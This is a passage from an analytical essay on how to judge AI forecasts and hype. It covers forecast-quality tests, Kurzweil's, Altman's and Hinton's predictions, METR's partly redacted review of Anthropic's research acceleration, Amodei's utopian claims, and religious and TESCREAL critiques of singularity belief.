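That gives about a 12% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years and 41% in the next fifty, with a median wait of 71 years and a 26% chance that it takes more than two centuries. These numbers are unsuitable as a forecast, because the rule leaves out all knowledge of computers and brains, and counting from a different year changes the result. But even after seventy years of failure, the rule gives human-level AI about a one-in-eight chance of arriving within a decade, without counting any evidence that machines have improved.

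## How a credible forecast differs from hype

Hype is a claim that goes further than its evidence in a way that draws attention, money or status. Such a claim can still come true, because whether it is hype depends on the evidence that existed when someone made it.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The forecasters were badly wrong, but they made an honest error, because they named an event, a date and a probability, and had nothing to gain from the mistake.

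Optimism is a tendency to read the evidence hopefully. A researcher who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, when a more neutral reading supports 15%, is being optimistic, but anyone can see the number and dispute it. The same researcher would be engaging in hype by telling an audience that AGI is coming by 2030 without mentioning the 70% chance that it won't arrive by then.

Hype differs from lying because people who hype AI may well believe what they say. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that didn't work. He points out that AI companies have built their industry on a technology that verifiably works in many fields. Hype needn't be cheerful, since frightening claims about AI can also go beyond the evidence, as can dismissive ones.

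### Where hype comes from

AI companies have to pay for chips and power stations years before anyone can see what these will produce. They raise the money by telling investors what AI will be able to do, and investors are easier to persuade when the promised advances are bigger and sooner.

Rivalry also pushes companies to promise early dates. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who believe AGI will transform society also come to believe that they must build it first. If one company promises AGI in three years, a rival that says fifteen may lose investors and staff. Such promises can even help make themselves come true, because they attract money for chips, and more chips would bring AGI sooner if its arrival depends on computing power. Even so, the company didn't have enough evidence for the promise when it made it.

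Hype can also arise when no forecaster exaggerates. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) observes that the best way to attract attention in technology is to make bold claims. Suppose that a hundred forecasters honestly estimate the wait for human-level AI, that their median is 15 years, and that their estimates follow a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm. The five earliest estimates then lie below about

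15 × e^(−1.645 × 0.8) ≈ 4 years.

If newspapers quote only those five, their readers will think that experts expect human-level AI within four years.

Forecasters can also pick selectively from their own records. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, so Babson advertised the forecasts that had come true. Someone who makes ten unrelated predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true, has a 97% chance of having at least one success to advertise.

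Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. In February 2025 Altman said AGI was "coming into view" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). The phrase suggests that AGI is near, but gives no date by which it should have arrived. Sceptics use vague words too. That same month, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". AI companies have since combined larger training runs with much more reinforcement learning, and a defender of the claim can discount any later progress by saying that this isn't pure scaling.

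### Six tests

A forecast is easier to trust if it has

- a defined event;
- a date with a probability;
- a stated mechanism, with quantities that others can check;
- public reasons;
- a history of revision in both directions;
- a conclusion no wider than its argument.

None of these guarantees that a forecast is credible, and some good forecasts lack one or two of them.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, found that many experts made forecasts too vague to check. Harford gives the example of a warning that a country may soon face a currency crisis, which sounds authoritative but doesn't define what would count as a crisis. Defining the event solves that problem, but the forecaster can still choose the wrong event to predict. Harford also describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in instructions per second.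 The company hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast of total demand could not have saved its business.

Without a date, a forecast can't fail. The probability matters because it makes exaggeration costly. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

(p − o)²,

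where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that someone privately gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. If they say 30%, they should expect a score of

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If they say 90% to impress people, they should expect a score of 0.57, which is much worse. But the forecast can't be scored until the deadline has passed, and until then an invented number looks as precise as a careful one. Harford makes this complaint about "P(doom)", the chance people give to AI killing everyone. He doubts anyone knows how to estimate it sensibly.

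Outsiders can test a forecast before its date if it gives a mechanism with quantities. John Crox, for example, put newer growth rates into the model descended from Cotra's and got a different answer. But a forecast can use real quantities and still rest on a bad mechanism. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, inferred a general law of accelerating progress, and applied it to thought. As Fisher and Severini recount, he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Anyone could check his coal figures, but they had little to do with this conclusion.

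When a forecaster publishes their reasons, readers can judge the argument without trusting the forecaster. This doesn't help when the best evidence is a trade secret, and the published reasons may not be the ones that convinced the forecaster.

Revision is a check on whether a forecaster responds to evidence. Someone who uses evidence well can't know which way the next piece will push them, because if they expected to be more confident next month, they should be more confident now. In symbols, the current probability should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a forecaster at 30% might think there is a one-in-four chance of a test result that would move them to 60%. The other result must then move them to 20%, since

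0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

A forecaster whose confidence rises after good results but never falls after bad ones is responding to something other than evidence. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so readers can check its record for this pattern. The test can be unfair over short periods, because several surprises in a row may justify revisions in the same direction.

The last requirement is that the conclusion go no further than the argument supports. Readers most often have to check this one themselves, because the exaggeration may come from people other than the forecaster. Many people took METR's 2025 study of time horizons as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the study has little to do with AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. A conclusion can also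 be too narrow, since researchers who claim only what their data prove will never warn of anything new.

### Six statements about AI

The statements below are all about what AI can or will do. None of the people or companies who made them gave a numerical probability.

| Statement | What would settle it | By when | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | A strict Turing test, under the terms of a bet | 2029 | He bet on it |
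| Kurzweil: the singularity | Nothing agreed | 2045 | Near-certainty |
| Altman: superintelligence | Nothing agreed | "A few thousand days" from September 2024 | "Possible" |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | No test named | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | "Completely obvious" |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | A test score | September 2026 | Stated as fact |
| Newport: OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligent AI | Superintelligence, undefined | No date | Stated as fact |

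Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google, has expected machines to reach the human level by 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Few forecasts define their event as carefully as this bet does. Under its rules, three judges each interview four candidates, one of them a machine, for two hours apiece.

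Kurzweil bases his forecast on the "law of accelerating returns". As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off. He thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. People can check the figures for computing power, which have mostly supported him. He expected the software to come from scientists working out how the brain functions, but progress has come from training networks on text instead. If a machine passes the test in 2029, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reason. He has also kept the same date for more than 25 years, through several very different periods in AI. He may have been right from the start, but nothing in that record shows that evidence could change his forecast.

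Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 is hard to check. He has defined the singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and two honest people could disagree about whether that had happened. He also connects his law of accelerating returns to the formation of matter after the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". A trend in the price of computing can't support such broad claims. His 2029 date for human-level AI deserves to be judged separately, and it now falls among the dates that many AI researchers and company heads give.

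Altman wrote in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. Two thousand days from then ends in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038. Since he called it only possible, even 2038 could pass without proving him wrong, yet a reader comes away thinking that superintelligence is close. His reason was that deep learning works and keeps improving with scale. Many people accept that, but it doesn't imply any particular number of days. Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion, though the timing doesn't make the claim false or insincere.

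OpenAI has also done better than this. In 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, but the goal had a deadline and the announcement includes a definition that outsiders can dispute.

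At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have ended, and hospitals still need radiologists. Neural networks did become good at finding particular diseases in images, so he had grounds for a narrower claim. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and discuss cases with other doctors. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Following his advice would have made a shortage of doctors worse, but his prediction looks more like overconfidence than hype, because he had little to gain from it.

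OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 describes a result, not a forecast, but it shows how a true number can be used to support too broad a conclusion. To play the test's games, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the screen, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra with two harnesses and published both scores, so readers can see how much the harness matters. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's notes, and 62.7% with the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison with other companies' models. "Saturates" is accurate only for the first score. That score is still relevant to customers, who can use good harnesses too, but it measures the model and the added software together.

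In September 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, stated flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI". If he meant that they couldn't do it that month, hardly anyone would disagree. If he meant that they never will, he needed a definition of superintelligence and far more certainty than anyone has about the next ten or twenty years. As it stands, the claim can't be proved wrong until superintelligence exists. It has much the same flaw as Altman's claim, and it sounds sober only because it is sceptical.

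### The argument from interest

Many people distrust forecasts from AI companies because the companies profit when others believe them. Anthropic, for example, was preparing in November for a share offering that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes as possibly the largest ever. The distrust is reasonable, and readers can estimate roughly how much is warranted.

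Suppose that a reader gives near-term human-level AI a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. An independent expert then says that it is near. If the expert would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of

80 ÷ 20 = 4,

to 1 to 1, or 50%. A company head might say it 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The odds then rise by a factor of only about 1.2, and the chance goes from 20% to 23%.

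If the company head would say the same thing whatever the truth, the statement is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 20%. Someone who hears a company head predict AGI and concludes that AGI must be far away has discounted the prediction too much.

Telling which claims serve a speaker's interests is also harder than it looks. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, accuses company heads who warn about AI of wanting regulations that keep out competitors. Others think the warnings advertise a product by making it sound powerful. In November, Meta's AI chief wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and in the same post urged the industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The statement could serve Meta or harm it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that company heads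 may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger can be catastrophic. Critics also have interests, since a reputation for seeing through hype brings readers and invitations to speak.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason for doubt when listeners have to take the speaker's word, but it has no bearing on an argument they can check. In July 2026, an Anthropic employee announced that an AI model had resolved a mathematical problem open since 1939. Anthropic stood to gain, but mathematicians could check the mathematics themselves. Verification was complete by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

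Vested interests can still affect which arguments the public sees. If a company runs ten experiments and publishes only the two most impressive, readers get a misleading picture even though both results are sound. Asking for the other eight results is more useful than speculating about the company's motives.

### When the evidence is secret

Readers can check only part of the case for METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, and must take METR's word for the rest, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from the public report. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that all METR could do was state how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a finding depended on that material. Infobae reports that METR admits the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

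Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. Both reasons may be good, but what remains after the redactions is still not an argument the public can check for itself.

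METR is at least a more credible source than Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other faults, it found that a staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. A reviewer's agreement with a company is stronger evidence if the reviewer sometimes rejects the company's case, for the same reason that the independent expert's word was stronger evidence in the example above.

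METR isn't fully independent, though. Companies decide whether to give it access, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to those companies' employees. During the investigation, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who turned it down. Mother Jones reports these details and contrasts the arrangement with the strict rules for bank examiners. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under terms announced in October, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and can publish their assessments without approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of material, such as customer data and some details of its models' design.

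Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published measurements of how AI affects its own research. Mother Jones describes the data as richer than the data on Anthropic and the conclusion as much more modest. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's models had improved only slightly faster than before. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI chose what to publish. Still, a forecaster who assumes that the whole industry has doubled its pace is now going beyond the public evidence.

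### What the hype critics get right

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the best-known case against AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term that covers many unrelated technologies, and think promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both make the products look more powerful than they are. They advise people to ask what exactly a system automates, how it was evaluated, and who benefits.

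Several of the statements above would have been better if the speakers had answered these questions. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes the related point that talk of "superintelligence" reduces speed, recall, reasoning and judgement to a single quantity that engineers can simply increase. Some AI systems solve research problems in mathematics but struggle with messy office projects, which is good evidence that a system can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

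The critics' strongest objection is to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present it as certain and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Once people accept that AI is unstoppable, questions about cost and accountability sound like obstruction. No careful forecaster claims that certainty. Even the AI Futures Project gives probabilities, and these assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

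But superintelligence could be close even if people profit from saying so. Bender and Hanna also call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", which suggests narrow limits on what the models can do. The phrase fairly describes how they produce their output, but it has been a poor guide to their abilities, since they now correctly answer some research-level mathematics problems.

When people act on a warning and nothing happens afterwards, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was hype. The ITWeb article compares talk of superintelligence to the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, which made a repairable fault look like an apocalypse. But the fault was real, and repairing it took a lot of work.

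### From capability to social effect

People who forecast what AI will be able to do often also forecast how it will change society. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, separated the two in November 2026. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but he finds this hard to reconcile with how little daily life has changed, and asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

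Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a new method affects the economy only after somebody builds a product, organizations adopt it, and people change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, which faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove. A hospital, for example, can't use a diagnostic program until it knows how often the program fails and who is responsible when it does. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. Most observers were surprised that people became attached to AI companions, and the wave of AI election manipulation that was expected hasn't happened.

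The available figures fit this account. According to Todd, workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected. Suppose that AI saves a fifth of the time on those tasks. The same work then takes

1 − 0.057 × 0.2 ≈ 0.989

of the former hours, and output per hour rises by about 1.2%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.4% a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. So Hanania's missing growth is less puzzling than he suggests. The combined revenue rate of $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 shows strong demand, but it is only about a tenth of one per cent of world output. Revenue also doesn't show whether the companies made a profit or how much their customers gained.

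The same arithmetic shows that the effects may not stay small. Todd expects AI to assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027. If it also halved the time those tasks take, output per hour would be more than 6% higher than without AI, and the growth would be easy to see.

"Normal" may also be a misleading word for what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of their work. If that reading is right, the "normal technology" view is mostly a dispute about how soon and how suddenly the change will come.

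The people Williams affectionately calls crazy expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, soon surpass the best humans at almost everything, and transform the world shortly afterwards. He doubts them, partly because changes so large are rare and predictions of them need unusually strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these people are wrong about speed and scale. He says none of the arguments he knows is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side may be right.

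The argument from slow adoption relies on past technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption, and this is its main weakness. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off, and the motors couldn't help with the redesign. Human-level AI could do much of the equivalent work, such as rewriting a company's software or training its staff, but it couldn't make a regulator approve a drug sooner or a court accept a new rule on liability. Past technologies are therefore a good guide to how quickly people will adopt today's AI tools, a less reliable guide to what would follow human-level AI, and an even weaker guide to when it will arrive. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow, expect most workplaces to look familiar in 2032, and still give human-level AI an even chance of existing by then.

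## Utopian promises and the comparison with religion

Some forecasters expect AI to end poverty and disease, and a few expect it to end death. Critics reply that these promises repeat the religious hope of heaven, with a computer in place of God. The comparison fits some of the promises well, but it is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

Four claims often come as a package:

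- Human-level AI will arrive soon.
- It will lead to machines far more intelligent than people.
- Those machines will end scarcity, disease or death.
- History has been heading this way all along.

Each claim needs premises that the others don't supply, so a good argument for one of them can leave the rest unsupported.

### From human-level AI to the end of disease

Vinge quotes I. J. Good's classic argument for expecting intelligence far greater than that of humans. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, which would start recursive self-improvement.

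This assumes that machines much cleverer than people are possible, and that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. The second assumption fails in the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the loop of improvements gradually weakens. Vinge also described a more modest outcome, "weak superhumanity", in which a human-level mind only runs faster. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a century's thinking in a year, but it might never have an idea that a person couldn't.

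*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes what might follow from "powerful AI" if everything goes right. Such AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. AI has since proved unsolved theorems, one of the abilities he listed. But by Anthropic's measure, its model leads only about a quarter of the company's research and development.

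A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking every year. Amodei nevertheless expects biology to advance only about ten times as fast, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells grow at their own pace, many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish, and doctors may have to follow patients for years. He points out that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

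His case for a tenfold gain is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that the same people often make them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. That delay is some evidence that more talent would help. The repeated successes of the same scientists are weaker evidence, because a scientist who has made one important discovery also gets more money and better students.

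Some of Amodei's predictions go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and he infers that human scientists are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. With AI, he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. But after a hundred years of falling by 2% a year, the death rate would still be

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of what it is now. A 95% reduction would take about 148 years, half as long again as the most progress he expects AI to fit into a decade.

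Amodei also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. Much of that rise came from preventing child deaths. If 30% of people die at birth and the rest live to 60, life expectancy is 0.7 × 60 = 42 years. If every baby survives, it rises to 60, even though adults live no longer than before. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, but he still extends the trend. The trend is very weak evidence that anyone will learn to slow ageing.

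He is less sure that AI will end poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year. Over ten years, that would raise income per person from $2,000, roughly the present figure for sub-Saharan Africa, to about $12,400 if population stayed the same. He says this won't happen by default, and that corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy. So even if he is right about medicine, the rest of the utopia depends on what people and governments do.

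Moravec and Kurzweil promise more than Amodei does. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) recounts how they expect people to "upload" their minds into machines and live forever as software. Technicians would have to scan a living person's brain and emulate it, which nobody can yet do even for a worm. The copy would also have to be the same person. Moravec and Kurzweil think it would be, because they consider a person to be a pattern that either a brain or a machine can carry. But if the original person survived the scan, there would be two people with the same memories, and the one with the biological body would still expect to die. Building more powerful computers wouldn't settle whether the copy counts as that person's survival.

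They even expect machines to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. This would work only if those details survived somewhere after the brain decayed. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he doesn't expect it within ten years of powerful AI.

The claim about history is the hardest to support. Moravec and Kurzweil argue that evolution, continued by technology, leads inevitably to supremely intelligent machines. Amodei makes a gentler claim, that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation add up over time and that AI is a faster way to "where humanity was already headed". Yet earlier in the essay he says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and recalls that just before the two world wars, people thought they had put war behind them. Those people presumably had the same intuitions about fairness.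 Even if history has a direction, we can't infer from it when human-level AI will arrive.

Amodei also warns that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. He dislikes it when company leaders talk as if they alone will bring about the world after AGI, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He mostly follows his own advice, naming limits on what intelligence can do and saying repeatedly that he may be wrong. His last pages are less restrained. He expects many people to be moved to tears, and calls the prospect "a thing of transcendent beauty". His language is most emotional where he offers the least evidence, though that doesn't make his claims about biology wrong.

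### The structure of an apocalypse

Geraci, a scholar of religion, gives the most detailed comparison. He calls the beliefs of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI" because they have the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then die |
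| What will end it | God will soon intervene | Technology will soon produce transcendent machines |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world inside computers |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | Software, with a virtual body if wanted |
| The dead | God resurrects them | Machines simulate them |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Evolution and accelerating progress lead there |

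The parallels are close, and some of the religious language comes from Kurzweil himself, who has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian, compares him with Hal Lindsey, who wrote bestsellers about biblical prophecy. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream of escaping the body among more recent technologists.

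Geraci also claims that Jewish and Christian ideas, widespread in Western culture, produced these beliefs about machines. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "buddha-nature", though he also denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

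The contrast between Japan and the United States shows that people can give robots a religious meaning without hoping to escape the body through them. It is weaker evidence that Christianity caused the Western forecasts, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Western writers also disagree about whether people will leave their bodies behind. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

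Geraci deliberately leaves open whether the forecasts are accurate. He is concerned that religious hopes influence how governments and companies choose which research to fund, and he wants the public to debate those hopes. He could be right about this even if human-level AI arrives in 2030.

### Whether the belief rests on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord (2011) assess whether belief in the Singularity is rational and conclude that people who hold it are fideists. Bollenbaugh (1994), in *Faith and Fideism*, explains fideism as the view that religion rests on faith rather than on reasoning or evidence. The Bringsjords use "the Singularity" to mean only that machines will come to exceed human intelligence, so they leave out immortality. They published a full version of their argument with Paul Bello in 2012.

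1. The Singularity would be a momentous event that nobody has seen and that is remote in time, like the miracles in which Christians believe.
2. Belief in such an event is rational only if a proof or observations support it strongly enough.
3. No proof supports belief in the Singularity.
4. Observations don't support it strongly enough either.
5. Anyone who believes without such support is a fideist.
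6. Therefore, people who believe in the Singularity are fideists.

They add that the Singularity may happen all the same. They also think scientists and engineers shouldn't take fideists seriously.

To defend premise 3, the Bringsjords attack Chalmers's claim that human-level AI will exist unless something prevents it. If human minds can do something that no ordinary computer can, as Penrose suspects, AI on ordinary computers will never reach the human level. Since nobody can rule this out with certainty, a proof cannot rely on Chalmers's claim. Michael Anissimov, a futurist, replied that cognitive science gives no reason to think people have such powers. He is probably right, but the Bringsjords' argument requires only that such powers be possible.

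In his reply, Vinge agreed that the Singularity can't be proved but thought this hardly mattered, because pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics. It is reasonable to expect next year's chips to be faster than this year's, even though nobody can prove that either.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 4, and the evidence has changed since 2012. The chapter proposed a milestone in which a computer writes a program from a mathematical description of what the program should do, and AI models now do this routinely. One kind of system has also acquired a wide range of abilities, which supports the expectation of human-level AI. But no one has seen a machine far beyond people in every field, and the evidence that AI can keep improving itself is still thin. The Bringsjords also complained that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence,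 and many forecasts still lack this explanation.

Stronger beliefs need more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Religion* describes evidentialism as the view that a belief is justified only if it is "proportioned to the evidence". By that standard, no one is justified in being certain of a singularity by 2045, though modest evidence may justify giving it a 15% chance.

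The Bringsjords and Bello also rely on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. This makes a package of uncertain claims look stronger than it is, because their probabilities multiply, as they do for the five premises about computing power. If each of four claims has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only 41%, so a person can find every step likely and still have good reason to doubt the utopia.

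"Fideist" is a strange word for people who argue from charts. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noticed that the chapter acknowledges arguments for the Singularity and sets out to debunk them. If those arguments are bad, the believers have reasoned badly rather than decided to do without reasons. The Bringsjords' argument works well against people who are certain of the Singularity, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who gives moderate probabilities and explains them.

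### Ideology and money

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why anyone is trying to build AGI. Their 2024 paper, as summarized by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the goal to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to overcome human limits through technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. The paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics.

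Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share an ancestry, since eugenicists developed transhumanism in the 20th century. They think the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movements' preoccupation with IQ. They also say the movements share a belief about the end of history, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius quotes Torres describing the paradise as one of radical abundance, immortality and a civilization spread across the stars, with superintelligent AGI as the most direct way to get there.

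Gebru and Torres mostly cite money as evidence of the movements' influence. Present and former billionaires connected with the movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, which the two think has motivated much of the work on AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that builders of AGI use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for the harm their systems already do.

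Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* objects that a hostile reader can find someone in any large movement who has said something despicable, then use it to label everyone else. The objection is fair when whole communities are charged with prejudice. It is weaker against the claim about money, because a few rich believers can pay for a great deal of research by people who don't share their beliefs.

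Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticizes the same circle in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Horgan (2025), another science writer, reports in a sympathetic account, *The Singularity Cult*, that Becker asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are possible, whether they are desirable, and what their promoters want. In a talk about the book, Becker showed clips of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos calling "stasis" the greatest problem facing humanity and Sam Altman saying that climate change won't be particularly difficult to address once there is a really powerful superintelligence.

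Altman's remark leaves out several premises. Engineers already know how to generate electricity without burning coal, and much of the remaining difficulty is in paying for the change and getting governments to agree on it. A superintelligence might help a lot by making clean power much cheaper, but governments would still have to ratify any treaty. Amodei likewise lists "constraints from humans" among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. Horgan adds that the data centres built in pursuit of superintelligence are making climate change worse.

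### What is left of the charge

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the goal came from, human-level AI could still be near, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis. Astronomers later detected radiation left over from a hot early universe, which supported his idea regardless of his religion.

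Origins do matter when listeners rely on agreement among forecasters. Ten people who read the same books, talk to one another and depend on the same donors will probably make similar mistakes. Suppose that their errors are equally large on average and that any two of them have errors with a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their forecasts is then only as useful as averaging those of

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

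independent forecasters. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with the movements, has been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, where both Carlsmith and Cotra made their estimates. This doesn't make their calculations wrong, and anyone can check them. But when people from this circle agree on a date, readers shouldn't count each of them as a separate witness.

One objection to Geraci's comparison is that a warning can resemble religious prophecy and still be true. Climate scientists also warn of a coming catastrophe, blame human conduct and call for a change of ways, but that resemblance is no reason to doubt their measurements. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that climate scientists have earned their credibility. In a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all 17 correctly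 projected warming, and 10 came close to the actual rate. The essay argues that AI researchers have no such record and no concrete data, so their warnings are closer to those of evangelical Christians who expect the end times.

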